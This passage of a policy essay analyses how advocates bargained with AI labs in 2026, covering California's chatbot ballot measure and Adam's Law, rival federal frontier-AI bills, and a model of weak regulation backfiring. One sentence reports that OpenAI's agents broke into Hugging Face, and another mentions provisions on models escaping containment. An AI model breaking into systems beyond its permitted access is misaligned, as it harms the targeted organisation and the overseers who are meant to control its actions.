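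Advocates can also try to influence voters. In November 2026 voters backed efforts to restrict data centres and gave Democrats control of the next Congress. Gil (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* that two days later OpenAI promised to limit its use of nondisclosure agreements with public officials and to pay the energy costs of future data centres that it owns and operates. OpenAI had probably prepared the announcement before the vote, so the result can't fully explain it. The promises dealt with local complaints, not catastrophic risk. Voters who want concessions on catastrophic risk will probably have to make it an election issue too.

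Public anger also seems to have affected election spending. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, the committee that campaigned against Bores. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Brockman would not keep that promise after an intense backlash.

Polls are weaker evidence than elections. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, mention a poll for their newsletter, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Respondents give up nothing by saying this, and some might answer differently if the question mentioned China pulling ahead. A lab has more reason to worry if candidates start to win or lose because of their position on a slowdown.

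### A ballot measure in California

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a chatbot safety bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. Common Sense proposed a ballot initiative, which gave it a stronger bargaining position than an endorsement would have, because the initiative could become law without the governor or the companies agreeing to it.

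OpenAI responded with its own initiative, the second in California on AI chatbots (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CalMatters (2026) reported that it largely repeated existing law. Under the terms of both initiatives, whichever got more votes would win. The Office of Senator Padilla, who wrote the existing law, objected that any further protections would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature.

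On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their initiatives. Common Sense Media's announcement (2026) listed age checks, independent safety audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children, with the state attorney general enforcing the rules. OpenAI's lobbyists had fought a similar bill a few months earlier, but the company now supported a measure that Common Sense had written. The group's own initiative was an outside option in Nash's sense, and it probably helped persuade OpenAI to negotiate.

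Other advocates thought Common Sense had settled for too little. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that the group had negotiated without the other child and consumer advocates who had been lobbying with it. His organisation and another warned that the measure covered only "severe harms" and would shield companies from liability for harm to children's mental health. Bennett also noted that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure later. The deal might have improved the law immediately, but it would have weakened the advocates' position in later negotiations.

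Decrypt reported that more than two dozen groups then asked OpenAI to dissolve its ballot committee and step back while legislators worked on a bill. By late March Common Sense Media itself was supporting new legislation from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Buffy Wicks and Steve Padilla (*Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids*, 2026). In September Newsom signed Adam's Law, a law from the same three legislators that is named after a teenager who died by suicide after consulting ChatGPT.

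The law requires crisis support, age verification and parental controls, and makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. The ballot measure's critics had been particularly worried about liability. OpenAI took part in the negotiations, which sometimes became heated, and said afterwards it was happy to support the bill. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law's requirements because it doesn't allow users under 18.

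The dissenting groups had a legislature willing to write its own bill. Without one, their refusal might have left the ballot measure as the best offer available. They were also campaigning about harm to children, which most voters understand immediately. Advocates of a speed limit on AI research have a much harder case to explain.

OpenAI also changed its position on regulating catastrophic risk in California. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Advocates had been arguing for stronger rules for years, but the accident probably made them harder to oppose.

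### Rival bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that paired federal AI rules with three years of preemption, during which federal law would override state law. One safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because its preemption was so sweeping. He wanted Congress to fix the bill, which was more useful than endorsing or rejecting it whole.

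The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and reached Congress in July. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders asking that a federal law include binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

Anthropic was also circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would consider the harm of blocking the model, but Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode,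 noted that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden state frontier safety laws without letting the department set stronger standards later.

The draft fell short of the blocking power Amodei had proposed in June. After advocates attacked it, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei took a firmer position on state laws and blocking models in Part 2 of his essay.

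By then there was a stronger alternative. On November 19 three representatives, including one Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act soon afterwards, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. The table compares Hashim and his colleagues' descriptions of these bills with Anthropic's October draft.

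| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | What the government can do | State safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Ask a court to block a model | Overrides those on frontier AI |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Leaves stronger ones in place |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approve or reject each advanced model before release | Leaves stronger ones in place |
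| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Set standards, block releases, limit the growth of capabilities | Leaves stronger ones in place |

We can't tell how much the advocates' criticism contributed to Amodei's firmer position, because the elections and the SAFE AI outline came in the same six weeks, and he may have disagreed with parts of the draft all along. But Anthropic's public terms did improve as the alternatives became stronger, which Nash's model predicts. Advocates should still check whether the next draft from Anthropic's lobbyists matches the essay.

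These alternatives are weaker than they look. The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor, and although it would create emergency powers almost at once, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. Suppose the bill has a 25% chance of passing and would be worth 80 to advocates if it took effect immediately, but only 40 after the delay. The delay then cuts the value of their outside option from 20 to 10. Removing it would strengthen their position as much as doubling the bill's chance of passing.

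### When a weak rule is worse than none

A partial offer can leave the public worse off even if it doesn't override any state law. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts the system, perhaps for hospitals. The developer chooses the system's level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. Each pays the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest version, their joint revenue equals the final level of safety.

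Suppose the developer and the specialist share the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose the government requires a level of 0.49, slightly below what they already reached together, but only from the specialist. The developer stops contributing because it knows the specialist will have to reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist then has to supply the whole 0.49, so its profit drops to about 0.005, while the developer's rises to 0.245.

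The damage is greater when the required minimum is lower. At 0.38, the developer still does better by contributing nothing, and safety falls by almost a quarter.

A strict rule for both companies works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must raise the level to 1, safety doubles and each company makes 0.25, more than it made without regulation. A private agreement couldn't achieve this, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would gain by adding less than it had promised.

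The model leaves out harm to anyone except the two companies and assumes that safer products always bring in more money. Real labs may also keep investing in safety to avoid lawsuits. Still, the model gives advocates a reason to be wary of a law that regulates hospitals and banks that use AI but puts no duties on the lab that trained it. If the lab would respond by investing less in safety, advocates are right to refuse that law even when no better bill is available.

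### How closely to work with the labs

Yudkowsky and Soares advise policymakers who are convinced of the danger to give lab heads no sway. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they argue that a plan that fails if Altman or the head of Google says no "is no plan at all". They would consult independent researchers, along with experts on chips, data centres and monitoring. If a government needed a lab head's input, they would reluctantly suggest Hassabis, because he has kept his word more consistently than the other lab heads they have dealt with.

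This treats governments as the real players and labs as companies that governments can overrule. That is sensible advice about who should have a veto. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect lab heads to "vociferously object to" the right plans, and such objections are a less reliable test of a plan. In Laufer and colleagues' model, both companies prefer a strict rule to none, so a lab's approval doesn't prove that a rule is weak.

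Under the AI Futures Project's plan, as Lifland describes it, America would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach an international agreement. If China still seemed determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The plan assumes that the race might be a stag hunt, and the slow resumption is the fallback if it is not. Meanwhile, the project supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. Advocates can also support these proposals without accepting Amodei's view that a pause is undesirable.

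Mowshowitz accepts good rules and presses for more. He agrees with Amodei about preserving liability and letting states go further, but he considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He treats the politics as a repeated game in which each law can lead to a better one. That works only if the current law doesn't block the next, so his opposition to broad preemption of frontier safety laws is essential to the strategy.

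Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to working for the companies at all. In November 2025 the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, although he thought companies like it had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called him a sellout. Her position makes most sense if labs depend on the skills and reputations of people who worry about safety, and if enough of those people would refuse. If a lab can easily find a replacement, one person's refusal mostly changes who does the work, though it can still keep that person's reputation from making the lab look safer than it is.

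People who try to influence labs from inside assume they can make a real difference to how carefully a company behaves. This is more plausible for technical safety work than for lobbying, since a lab can sell a more reliable model but usually pays lobbyists to protect its interests. An employee who stays can still resign later, and may know more by then. But salary and shares make leaving harder over time, so it is wise to decide beforehand what would justify leaving, and to tell someone outside the company.

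For advocates outside the labs, the events of 2026 favour Mowshowitz's approach. In California and in Congress, the critics rejected weak terms and supported or asked for something specific instead, and better terms followed. These are only two cases, and only California's has produced a law. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the world needs a complete halt would consider even the SAFE AI Act far too little.

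### Responding to a request

Advocates should begin by separating the safety rules in a company's proposal from the privileges it seeks. According to Hashim, Anthropic's October draft contained good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment, alongside the override of state laws. Advocates could endorse the security provisions by name and oppose the override, which would make it harder for the company to accuse them of opposing safety.

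If a lab asks for a rule that restrains it, advocates should find out how much risk the rule would remove and then try to strengthen it. They can ask when it takes effect, who chooses the evaluators, and whether the duties fall on the lab or only on its customers. If the lab wants something in return, advocates should judge that request separately, since they don't owe the lab a concession for accepting duties that protect other people.

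When a lab asks for restraints on its rivals, advocates should ask the same question about risk, and also ask what the lab would do with its advantage. If chip controls would give American labs a longer lead over China, Congress could pass them together with a waiting period before those labs use new models for research. Some of the extra time would then go to safety. A lab that wanted the controls but fought the waiting period would show that it mainly wanted the lead.

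A lab should get privileges only after someone independent has verified that it has done its part. For example, if a three-year federal preemption of state law began at once and the federal standards took 18 months to arrive, companies would spend the first half of that period under neither. Congress could instead start the preemption on the day evaluators confirmed that they had full access to every frontier lab, and end it if any lab withdrew that access. Labs would then have a reason to let the evaluators in quickly. Advocates who think any preemption would do more harm than good should oppose it even with this timing.

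Advocates should also vow to refuse only what they control. A group can keep a promise to withhold its own endorsement, but it can't guarantee that Congress will never override a state law. If it makes that guarantee and loses, labs will take its next refusal less seriously. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September avoided this mistake. It called its terms a minimum but didn't pledge to fight every bill that fell short, so its members can still support a flawed bill if the alternative is worse.
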